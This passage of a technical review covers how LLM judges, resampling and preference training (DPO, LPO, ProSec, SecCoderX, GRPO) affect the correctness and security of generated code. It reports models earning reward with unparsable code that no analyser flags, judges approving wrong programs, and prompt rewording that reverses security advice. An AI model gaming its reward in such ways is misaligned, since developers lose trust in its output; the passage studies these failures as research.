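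To choose among more than two programs, the judge votes on up to eight pairs, and the program with the most votes wins. The first version of the method drew each pair at random, so a good program could lose because it was rarely drawn. The revised version, where the judge is called JURIST, never repeats a pair, and with four candidates it compares all six possible pairs.

The table shows the share of correct picks on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, from four or eight candidates each.

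| Generator | Random pick | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 76.0% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| o4-mini (high) | 75.8% | 76.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 36.9% | – | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23.3% | 25.2% | 26.7% |

With DeepSeek's programs, the whole gain came from the 61 hard problems, where the share of correct picks rose from 54.9% to 73.8%. The gains for the two Qwen generators were only two to four problems. On the 148 hard tasks of BigCodeBench, the judge reached 35.9%, one task ahead of Skywork-o1 PRM, a process reward model.

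Reweighting improved the judge's choices only slightly. Over five runs on DeepSeek's programs, the untrained model chose correctly 79.9% of the time. Supervised training raised this to 82.4%, reinforcement learning without reweighting to 83.2%, and reinforcement learning with reweighting to 84.4%. In a larger comparison over ten runs, reweighting added 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.6.

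Skywork-o1 PRM chose correctly 68.7% of the time on DeepSeek's programs, while a random pick was correct 76.0% of the time. It did worse because its scores favoured the wrong programs, not because of ties.

### Which failures a different question can repair

When a judge gives two working programs the same score, a developer can find out why by using security tests to find pairs where only one program is secure, then asking the judge to compare the two directly. If the judge usually picks the secure program, its scores were too coarse, and pairwise judging or a finer score should help. This was the case for most of GPT-5's tied chat answers. If the judge picks correctly only about half the time, it can't detect the flaw, and a stronger or specially trained judge is needed.

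If two programs fail the same security test, a judge is right to call a tie. When asked to compare them as a pair, though, it will usually pick a winner anyway. For example, if both programs insert a visitor's text directly into a database command, the judge may prefer the one with clearer names or better error messages. This reduces the number of ties, but the chosen program is as vulnerable as the other. Fewer ties are therefore evidence of safer code only if tests show that the programs differed in security.

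The counts from *SPLASH* imply that a perfect selector would have gained about 6.2 points over all pools, which is a rough limit on the benefit. If Landesberg's recovery rates for pairs also applied to code, moving from separate scores to pairwise comparison would raise the gain from 1.3 points to 3.8. That improvement is worth having, but further work on the judge could then add at most another 2.4 points.

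Training a judge as Qin and colleagues did runs into the same limit. Their reward comes from functional tests, which a program with an SQL injection vulnerability can pass. If security tests replaced them, the judge would still learn nothing about security from a pair of equally insecure programs, because either choice would earn the same reward. A judge that only compares programs also has no way to indicate that the winner is insecure too, whereas one that rates each program separately can reject every candidate.

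## What happens when more programs are sampled for an imperfect judge

Even if a judge is allowed to reject every candidate, it will still approve some wrong programs, and each extra program gives it another chance to do so. Suppose every program a model writes for a task is wrong, and the judge approves 25% of wrong programs. If the model writes 16 programs instead of one, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge approves at least one rises from 25% to 99%.

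### The ceiling on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling FLaws*, studied this effect with unit tests in place of a judge. They collected many programs for HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python exercises, and kept the ones that passed the original tests. They then ran a larger set of tests on those programs and treated any that failed as false positives. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program from CodeGen turned every number into a whole number, so 2.5 became 2, but it still passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

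Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how much sampling can achieve with such a check. For one task, let a be the chance that a program is correct and the check accepts it, and let s be the chance that the check accepts a program at all. If the selector picks at random among the accepted programs, then

P(correct pick from N programs) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As the number of sampled programs, N, grows, the chance that the check accepts at least one of them approaches 1. The share of accepted programs that are correct doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling on the chance of selecting a correct program.

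Suppose 13% of programs for a hard task are correct, and a check accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The check then accepts 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25 = 35% of all programs, and 0.13 / 0.35 = 37% of those are correct, which sets the selector's ceiling. A pool of 16 contains a correct program 89% of the time, but the selector returns one only 37% of the time.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that more samples fully make up for rejecting correct programs, but not for accepting wrong ones. By Iyengar's formula, they make up for those rejections only if the check never accepts a wrong program. If the check in the example also rejected half of the correct programs, the ceiling would fall from 37% to 23%.

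Sampling more programs can raise a weaker model's accuracy only to a lower limit. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from a weaker model. For several models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling would let those models match it. Tasks with poor tests caused most of this effect. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with the generator's ability. The two results are compatible because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but those it does write are more likely to pass the tests.

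### When a wrong program costs more than none

Under Iyengar's formula, a larger pool never lowers the chance of returning a correct program. It can still make the developer worse off, because it also raises the chance of returning a wrong program instead of nothing. Stroebl and colleagues model this trade-off by valuing a correct program at 1, no program at 0, and a wrong program at −C. For Llama 3.1 8B, they treat 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The developer samples until a program passes or reaches the sampling limit. The table is calculated from these figures.

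| Limit on samples | Correct program | Wrong program | Nothing | Value if C = 1 | Value if C = 2 | Value if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.15 | −0.42 |

The best limit is two samples if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and one sample if it does two or four times as much harm. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, it is best not to use the model at all. These results ignore the resources needed for sampling and testing.

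Extra samples lose value because they go mostly to hard tasks. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two rejections it is 97%. On a hard task, a program the judge accepts is more likely to be wrong than correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics, where accepted answers were wrong more often on problems that needed more samples.

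Stroebl and colleagues also tested the trade-off on real programs, with 200 samples for each HumanEval task. At a cost ratio of 4, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. The false-positive rate rose steeply with more samples for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no explanation for the difference. The revised version of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* notes that the cost may far exceed the benefit in security-critical uses. If so, the right-hand column is the relevant one, or even that column is too optimistic.

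### When the highest scores go to wrong programs

When a judge gives graded scores, sampling more programs can lower the success rate. Iyengar shows that as the number of samples grows, the success rate of picking the top-scoring program approaches the share of correct programs among those with the highest possible score. That share can be lower than the share among all programs.

Suppose a judge's scores fall into three groups:

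- 5% of programs get a 10, and 20% of these are correct.
- 40% get a 9, and 60% of these are correct.
- 55% score lower, and 9% of these are correct.

A random program is correct 30% of the time. Picking the program the judge scores highest out of four raises this to 48%, because that program usually has a score of 9. The rate falls to 38% with 16 programs and 21% with 64, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a program with a misleading score of 10.

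Here the scores clearly separate the programs and change the choice, but they put wrong programs first, so finer scores or tie-breaking would not help. Ramesh and Huang suspected a different failure, in which scores lay too close together to change the choice. If every program ties, the judge picks at random and does no harm. A developer can check for wrong rankings by measuring true success at several pool sizes. If true success falls below the rate for a random pick, the judge is ranking programs in the wrong order.

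### Approval rose, but correctness barely moved

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how judge approval and true success change with the number of programs sampled. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, then judged them without seeing a reference solution or test results. The selector picked at random among the programs the judge approved, and hidden unit tests checked whether the pick was correct.

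The judge's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 0.20 with one sampled program and by 0.588 (95% interval 0.506 to 0.669) with 16. True success rose only from 0.27 to 0.29, so the approval rate for the chosen program must have risen from about 0.47 to 0.88. Almost all of the improvement seen by a developer who relied on the judge would have been false.

The judge had some ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. In a related test on the same problems, it approved about 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. If every problem were equally hard and those rates applied throughout, Iyengar's formula would predict a rise in true success from 27% to about 42%. The result may have fallen short of this because the judge mostly recognised easy problems, as GPT-5 did with chat prompts, or because few pools contained both correct and wrong programs. The gap alone doesn't show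 which explanation is right, because it would also grow if all 16 programs were wrong.

Zhou then had judges commit to their own solution before assessing the candidate. The table shows the gap with 16 programs. Every judge assessed the same 1,920 candidates.

| Judge | Assesses the candidate directly | Commits to its own solution first | Must write a complete program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
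| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Committing first reduced the 8B judge's gap by 0.151 but slightly increased the 1.7B judge's. Zhou attributes the increase to the smallest model's own solutions, which were mostly wrong and therefore a poor standard for judging others. He writes that the method helped every larger judge, but he gives a before-and-after comparison for only one of them, the 8B judge. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the chosen programs were better, since a judge can shrink the gap just by approving fewer programs.

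Using several judges helps less when their errors overlap. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B all approved the same 16% of wrong programs, more than twice the share that independent errors would produce. Prompt wording also affected how often a judge approved programs. Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate was 0.106 below the true success rate with a strict prompt and 0.722 above it with a lenient one.

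These results come from a small model that judged its own work. In other experiments, selection from large pools improved correctness. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) found that small judges choosing among ten programs beat random selection for all five generators tested. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used model-written tests to choose among 64 programs. With the original task descriptions, selection beat generating a single program in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows three of these combinations.

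| Generator and benchmark | Single program | Chosen from 64 | Perfect pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 52.1% | 75.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval+ | 64.5% | 72.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | 83.2% | 86.7% | 95.3% |

The results with a perfect pick show that a lack of good candidates was not the main limit. On 21% of HumanEval+ tasks, DeepSeek-Coder had written a correct program but the selector returned a wrong one. Some of these mistakes may come from ties, because several programs can pass all the generated tests.

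He and colleagues also added a false statement to the task descriptions, which made the selector miss an available correct program more often in all eleven combinations. The generator and the model writing the tests both read the false statement, so the tests tended not to cover the cases where the programs failed.

### What a syntax check caught

Sampling many programs can also hide damage to the generator. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, the judge's score fell by less than three points while the trained model's share of invalid Python rose from 0.42% to 66.90%, usually because of an extra closing bracket. The study also compares this damaged model with Qwen-2.5-7B, the model it was trained from, on 421 HumanEval and MBPP problems.

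The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, read each answer beside a reference solution but did not run the code. It approved 61% of the trained model's invalid answers and 83% of the valid ones. The study added a syntax check, which tests whether Python can parse the program, and compared the two models on answers from the second run.

| Problems solved (%) | Healthy, 1 attempt | Damaged, 1 attempt | Healthy, 128 attempts | Damaged, 128 attempts |
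|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 84.1 | 68.1 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| Judge and syntax check | 83.9 | 27.6 | 97.2 | 66.5 |
| Unit tests | 33.7 | 11.4 | 44.2 | 28.3 |

With 128 attempts, the judge could barely distinguish the models. The syntax check restored a 31-point gap and barely lowered the healthy model's score. The judge's scores were still inaccurate, since many programs that parse fail the tests. The unit-test figures are too low, because many MBPP prompts omit the function name that the tests expect.

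This study did not test selection, but its figures can be used to estimate how well it would have worked. Of the damaged model's answers, 67% were invalid, compared with 59% of those the judge approved. Picking an approved answer would therefore have been only slightly better than picking at random, while a syntax check would have removed every invalid answer. This fits Ramesh and Huang's finding that hard checks provided most of the gain from selection.

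The study doesn't explain the damage, so it isn't evidence that training on a judge's scores breaks code. A smaller judge was also more sensitive to the change, and its score fell by about 16 points. In a controlled test, however, adding a bracket to 60% of the healthy model's answers lowered the large judge's 32-attempt score by only 0.24 points.

### From correctness to security

All of these experiments measured correctness, but Iyengar's formula also applies to security if "correct" is taken to mean "working and secure". When a generator never writes a secure program for a task, the ceiling is zero, and a larger pool only gives the judge more chances to approve an insecure one. The sibling counts in *SPLASH* suggest that such tasks are common. False approvals might rise more slowly on these tasks than in the example of 16 wrong programs, because a judge that spots a flaw in one program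 will probably spot the same flaw in the others. For the same reason, a judge that misses the flaw may approve the whole pool.

The remedies are less likely to carry over to security. Having the judge commit to its own solution first should help only if that solution is secure, and the judge may leave out the same protection as the generator. No security check is both as fast and as reliable as parsing. Rejecting every program flagged by the static analysers from *SPLASH* would discard almost as large a share of the secure programs as of the insecure ones.

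False approvals matter less when the generator is already safe. Zhou points out that a judge's approval rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the share of chosen programs that are wrong. In *SPLASH*, 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs were insecure, so a judge could overstate their security by at most 6 percentage points, however many programs are sampled, unless selection favoured the insecure ones.

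## Training a model on the code that judges prefer

Developers can train the generator on a judge's rankings, so that its first program is more likely to be secure, instead of using the rankings to choose a program for each request. BoNBoN extends rejection sampling with a loss that contrasts the best and worst answers to each prompt. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) applied BoNBoN and a more common method, direct preference optimisation, to five models. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, training improved function in only 51% of cases and qualities such as readability and style in only 53%. They did not run a security benchmark.

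A model needs decisive pools to learn about security from its own samples, and these were scarce in *SPLASH*. Researchers who train models to write secure code therefore usually create pairs of secure and insecure code themselves, either by getting a model to write flawed code and collecting repairs or by having a stronger model write both versions.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred program y⁺ and a rejected program y⁻, the loss is

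−log σ(β × [(log π(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁺)) − (log π(y⁻) − log π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a program, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy made before training gives to it, and σ is the function in the Themis loss that turns any number into a probability. The constant β sets how much a given change from π₀ to π counts.

Suppose the pair is the two database programs from the start of this report, and the judge prefers the parameterised query (B) to the joined text (A). Before training, the log-probabilities are −20 for B and −19 for A, so the model is 2.7 times as likely to write A, the vulnerable program, as B. Neither value differs yet from the frozen copy's, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. After some training, B has risen to −18 and A has fallen to −22. With β = 0.1, the bracket is 2 + 3 = 5, σ(0.1 × 5) is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The model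 is now about 55 times as likely to write B as A.

The loss would also be 0.47 if B had fallen by 1 and A by 6, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible programs, to which the frozen copy assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The only training pair marks the first program as better than the second. If the trained model ends with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, its loss is zero, even though it writes the preferred program less often. Most of the probability is now on the third program, which was not in the pair and could be insecure. When Yin and colleagues tracked real models during DPO, the probabilities of preferred and rejected programs both fell, and those of the rejected programs fell further.

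DPO also ignores how far apart a judge's scores were. A pair that scored 10 and 1 has the same loss as a pair that scored 8.1 and 8.0. If both programs in the second pair have the same vulnerability, training will teach the model whatever else distinguishes them, such as clearer names.

Developers can filter answers by score before training, but a coarse judge limits how finely they can filter. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model whose developers had a judge rate sample answers from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. For the supervised stage before DPO, they kept only answers with full marks on all five. This and two other filters left between 77,370 and 95,512 answers from 113,796 coding prompts, depending on the reasoning effort set for the model that wrote the answers. A judge that gives most answers full marks can be used to remove bad ones, but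 its scores can't form preference pairs from the rest.

### Provoking flaws and keeping the repairs

Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *PROSEC*, started from the observation that only about 0.7% of ordinary coding tasks led a model to write code with a recognised weakness. Their method, ProSec, builds tasks that provoke chosen weaknesses and then has the model repair its own mistakes:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku lists situations in which a given CWE tends to arise in a given programming language.
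2. It rewrites ordinary tasks to fit those situations. A task to find the first non-repeating character in a string becomes a web application that also displays the string, which invites cross-site scripting (an attack that plants a script in a web page).
3. The model to be trained writes several programs for each new task, and a static analyser flags the vulnerable ones.
4. The same model receives the flagged program with a description of the flaw and writes several repairs. The analyser keeps those without warnings.
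5. Each repair and the vulnerable program it came from form a preference pair.

In ProSec, a static analyser labels the code, and no judge scores it. For each combination of language and CWE, the new tasks produced an average of 309 vulnerable programs, compared with 12 from the original tasks. The model receives extra information before it writes the repair, so ProSec can obtain a secure program for a task on which ordinary sampling would never produce one.

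Training only on these pairs can teach a model to add security measures everywhere, even where they break the program. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs for ordinary tasks, in which the ordinary program is preferred to the security repair. When choosing these pairs, they favoured ordinary programs that the model became less likely to write during a trial run as it became more likely to write the repairs, since security training was damaging those programs. With a tenth of the available ordinary pairs, the model wrote insecure code 5.9% of the time but scored 15.3% on general coding tasks. With 70% of them, it wrote insecure code 25.6% of the time and scored 45.1%.

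ProSec uses SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. SimPO averages the log-probability over a program's tokens and requires the preferred program to score higher than the other by a fixed margin. The table compares ProSec with training on SafeCoder's data, which come from real vulnerabilities and their fixes. The security test is CyberSecEval, a benchmark that uses prompts meant to elicit insecure code and checks the output with a static analyser.

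| Model and training data | Insecure programs | HumanEval, several languages | MXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, no extra training | 50.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, SafeCoder data | 44.7% | 28.9% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, ProSec data | 33.5% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B, no extra training | 52.0% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder data | 40.3% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec data | 26.0% | 29.0% | 39.9% |

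In these figures, ProSec makes code safer without making it less functional, but the two right-hand columns come from general coding tasks, so they don't show whether the safer programs on the security benchmark still worked. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, later ran the ProSec version of CodeLlama on CWEval's security tasks. Its functional score was 27.4%, down from 42.5% before ProSec training. ProSec is a rival to Wu and colleagues' own method, but the unit tests are CWEval's, and the result matches what Peng and colleagues found for SafeCoder.

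### Both versions from a stronger model

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write both the insecure and the secure program in each pair. Its dataset, DiSCo, starts from 534 descriptions of security issues and 75 Python libraries prone to them. For each of 10,000 prompts sampled from the possible combinations, GPT-4o wrote a task, the two programs, and an explanation of the flaw and the fix. The result is 9,987 pairs covering 431 CWE types.

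GPT-4o itself thus supplied the label for which program is secure, and the label was often wrong. The analysers CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. After GPT-4o revised its work once in response to their warnings, the share fell to 12.7%. StarCoder2-7B wrote insecure code 30.7% of the time after training on the unrevised pairs, but only 11.4% of the time after training on the revised ones. Removing the remaining flawed pairs made almost no difference, and three rounds of revision produced needlessly complicated code.

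The paper's second contribution is a loss called Localized Preference Optimization (LPO). A secure program and its insecure version may share nearly all their tokens. In DPO, shared tokens before the first difference cancel out, because both programs give them the same probability. Shared tokens after that point don't cancel, because they follow different code, so the loss can reward changes that have nothing to do with the flaw. LPO compares only the tokens that differ:

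Δ = β × [(sum of log π over differing tokens in y⁺)/|y⁺| − (sum of log π over differing tokens in y⁻)/|y⁻|]

loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α × (sum of log π over the other tokens of y⁺)

Here |y| is a program's length in tokens and γ is the required margin. In the database example, Δ would cover only the joined text and the placeholder that replaces it. The final term trains the model to keep writing the surrounding code properly. Without it, the model learned to produce fragments that could not be parsed, so no analyser would flag them.

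Before LPO, supervised fine-tuning trained each model to write the security explanation followed by the secure program. The table shows the share of parsable programs on the SecurityEval benchmark that had at least one analyser warning, then the share of general coding tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Original | Supervised | DPO | SimPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0 / 47.0 | 29.3 / 50.5 | 27.5 / 51.1 | 28.8 / 50.6 | 20.9 / 51.3 |
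| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6 / 30.4 | 31.1 / 36.5 | 29.9 / 36.2 | 32.9 / 37.0 | 15.6 / 37.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 / 27.4 | 27.4 / 37.1 | 27.8 / 36.7 | 27.6 / 36.5 | 14.7 / 28.7 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3 / 33.2 | 31.6 / 38.2 | 31.8 / 38.4 | 32.0 / 38.3 | 11.4 / 38.9 |

Imitating the secure programs roughly halved the rate of insecure code, and neither DPO nor SimPO improved much on that. LPO did, but it cost Mistral most of the coding ability gained in the supervised stage. Dropping the final term from the loss further lowered StarCoder2's share of insecure code, to 8.0%, but its coding score fell from 38.9% to 27.4%.

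The training also helped with weaknesses it had not covered. When DiSCo excluded every CWE that appears in two of the test sets, StarCoder2's insecure share on SecurityEval was 16.6%, compared with 56.3% originally. GPT-4o, the teacher model, had warnings on 53.2% of its programs even with a prompt about security. StarCoder2 probably did better than GPT-4o because each training prompt had named a specific weakness and the analysers' warnings had then led to corrections.

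CodeQL and Bandit guided the revision of the training data and scored the results, so part of the improvement may come from learning to avoid what those two tools detect. The security tests did not check whether the programs worked, so the same doubt applies to LPO as to ProSec.

### Imitation compared with preference

The small benefit from DPO in that table agrees with a direct comparison by Yin and colleagues. They made 3,145 pairs by using ProSec's methods to insert vulnerabilities into correct solutions to programming-contest problems, so the labels come from how the pairs were built. Supervised fine-tuning used only the clean solutions, while DPO used both versions. The table below shows the share of secure programs on CyberSecEval before training, then the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

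| Model | Secure before training | DPO alone | Supervised alone | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | +3.5 | +12.9 | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | +1.6 | +14.0 | +14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | +1.3 | +13.6 | +13.0 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | +1.2 | +13.0 | +13.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | +0.6 | +12.8 | +12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | +1.7 | +16.6 | +16.2 |

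DPO alone added 0.6 to 3.5 points, and supervised training added 13 to 17. Running DPO after supervised training helped three models and hurt three, by less than a point each time. Yin and colleagues argue that imitating an example is enough when no better answer exists, and that DPO helps when one does, as with efficiency. They count security among the cases with a verifiable best answer.

The advantage of imitation may be smaller than it appears in the data. Contest solutions rarely need databases, web pages or passwords, so a model that imitates them may write plainer code with less for the analyser to flag. A security rate doesn't measure whether that code does what the task requires.

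### Rewarding secure code that resembles the original

Wu and colleagues' method, SecCoderX, uses reinforcement learning in which the generator writes new programs throughout training and a reward model checks each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro creates the tasks from functions with known vulnerabilities. For each function, it suggests several kinds of software in which such code might appear, then writes a task for each kind that is likely to provoke the same flaw. This gave 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types in five languages.

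The reward model starts as Qwen3-8B and is trained in two stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes explanations for functions already labelled in vulnerability datasets. Each explanation describes what the code does, lists weaknesses it might have, and checks for them one by one. Qwen3-8B learns to reproduce the explanation and the verdict. In the second stage, it writes its own explanations for labelled functions and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label.

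In this work, the reward model is also given the CWE to check for, which raised its average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 64.0 to 67.9. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3. If half the test functions are vulnerable, a model that calls every function vulnerable scores 66.7. On the same assumption, SecCoderX's average precision of 59% and recall of 81% mean that it approves about 44% of secure programs and 19% of vulnerable ones. Its approval is therefore some evidence of security, but not reliable evidence. It can also approve a program that contains a flaw other than the one it was checking for.

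To stop the generator from earning rewards with empty or broken code, SecCoderX compares each program with the one that the untrained generator would have written. The total reward is

r = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format term is 1 if the code is inside a marked code block. Security is 2 if the reward model approves the program and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. Similarity compares the structure of the two programs, ignoring names, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to four imaginary programs.

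| Program | Format | Security | Length | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, similar length, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Rejected, similar length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Approved because it is empty | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| Approved, 60% longer, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −7.2 | −6.2 |

The formula discourages empty code, but it also penalizes thorough repairs of short programs. If a ten-line function needs six more lines to validate its input, the secure version receives −6.2 and the vulnerable original receives 2. Outside the permitted range, greater similarity makes the penalty larger. The reward also doesn't test whether a program works, so if the original program was broken, a secure version that is broken in the same way receives the full reward.

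Wu and colleagues measured success with the effective safety rate, which gives each secure program credit in proportion to how well it works and gives insecure programs none. For CWEval, they used its unit tests to measure how well each program works. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge this instead.

| Before → after SecCoderX (%) | CWEval: secure | CWEval: function | CWEval: effective safety | CyberSecEval: effective safety |
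|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.5 → 24.4 | 42.5 → 44.9 | 19.0 → 18.1 | 21.0 → 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32.8 → 42.0 | 59.1 → 56.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 26.5 → 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.6 → 38.7 | 60.2 → 56.1 | 32.9 → 34.3 | 32.0 → 37.3 |

SecCoderX raised effective safety by 2.0 to 3.5 points averaged over the two benchmarks, or 10 to 12% of its starting value. ProSec and SafeCoder lowered it for every model on both benchmarks, so SecCoderX is clearly the best of the three on this measure. The claim that it preserves function is weaker, because both Qwen models produced working code less often on CWEval, which checks function with tests rather than a judge. CWEval has only 119 tasks, and the 7B model's gain in effective safety there amounts to fewer than two tasks.

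In ablations on the 7B model, removing the security term from the reward lowered the average security rate by 6.0 points, almost the whole 6.5-point gain from training. Removing the length term lowered it by 5.7 points. Removing the similarity term raised security by 2.0 points and lowered function by 5.6, but effective safety, the paper's main measure, still rose by 0.5 points. Removing the format term raised effective safety by 0.6 points. Two of the four terms therefore did not help by that measure, though differences this small may be chance.

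### Equal rewards and magnified differences

SecCoderX trains both its reward model and its generator with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same task and judges each against the others. In its standard form, an answer's advantage is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose the generator writes four programs of similar length and the reward model approves one. Using the table above, their rewards are 7.6, 2, 2 and 2. The mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 2.42, so the approved program has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each.

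If the reward model rejects all four, every reward is 2, every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing from the task. (Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) This training therefore can't correct a mistake that the generator always makes, because the generator never writes the secure program that would earn the higher reward. ProSec and DiSCo avoid the problem by obtaining the secure version another way.

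If the reward model mistakenly scores one of several equally vulnerable programs higher than the rest, that program gets a large positive advantage, and the generator learns to write more programs like it.

Suppose the reward model approves all four programs, and one is slightly more similar to the original than the others. The rewards might be 7.62, 7.60, 7.60 and 7.60. The mean is 7.605 and the standard deviation 0.0087, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. A difference of 0.01 in structural similarity now gives a program the same advantage as being the only secure one in the group. Once the generator reliably satisfies the reward model on a task, further training on that task mostly teaches it to write code that resembles the original. This may partly explain why security rose when Wu and colleagues removed the similarity term.

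The calculation also applies to judges that give graded scores. Ramesh and Huang suspected that the judges' scores were too close together to change which program the selector chose. In GRPO, close scores would have had full influence, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. This is useful if those differences reflect security. But if four programs share one vulnerability and a judge gives the tidiest a 9 and the others an 8, the generator learns to write tidier vulnerable code. A selector that picked the tidiest program would do no harm, since all four are equally insecure, but training reinforces the preference over thousands of tasks and affects every program the generator writes afterwards.

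### Changing the wording of a prompt

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026), Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues argued that small changes to a prompt defeat methods for writing secure code. They tested three methods: SVEN, which uses prefix tuning; SafeCoder; and PromSec, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo until a static analyser finds nothing wrong. None of the three uses DPO or reinforcement learning. They did not test ProSec, which is a different method from PromSec.

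GPT-4o altered the comments in the prompts while leaving the task the same. One change turned security advice around, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". Another rephrased instructions as a beginner's questions, and others removed most of the comments. The researchers first scored the results by each method's own security measure:

- The share of secure programs from SVEN, with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, started at 93.7%. It fell by 13 points with reversed advice, 9 with beginner's questions and 2 with a single short question.
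- SafeCoder started at 89.0% and fell by 8.4 points with reversed advice and by 2 to 3 points with the other changes.
- PromSec started at 88% and rose with every change, by 2 to 10 points.

These drops are too small to support the claim that rewording undoes the methods' gains. The largest come from prompts that ask for insecure code, so a model that writes it is following instructions. The beginner's questions are a fairer test, and SafeCoder lost only 2.7 points on them.

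The more serious finding is that the methods rarely produced code that was both working and secure, even with unaltered prompts. Tessa and colleagues ran them on tasks from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check function and security together. CodeQL found no vulnerability in 66.3% of SVEN's expected outputs, 64.8% of SafeCoder's and 98.5% of PromSec's, but only 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3% passed the unit tests. In one case, PromSec wrote code with no recognisable vulnerability that crashed as soon as it received a request. With reversed advice, the pass rates fell to 1.3%, 2.8% and 3.1%.

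The study also reports a stricter rate, for code that passes the unit tests and satisfies CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. SafeCoder's stricter rate is given as 10.2%, which can't be right because only 3.0% of its code passes the unit tests alone. The unit-test figures are safer to use, but they don't show how much damage the methods did, because the comparison has no results for the same models without security training, and the models behind SVEN and SafeCoder were old and weak.

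This audit doesn't show that ProSec, LPO or SecCoderX would fail in the same way, but ProSec has a plausible weakness of its own. Its extra pairs teach the model to prefer a security repair when the task suggests a risk and ordinary code when it doesn't, so the model might write the vulnerable version when a prompt hides the risk. Rewording CWEval's tasks and running its tests on the model before and after training would show whether this happens.

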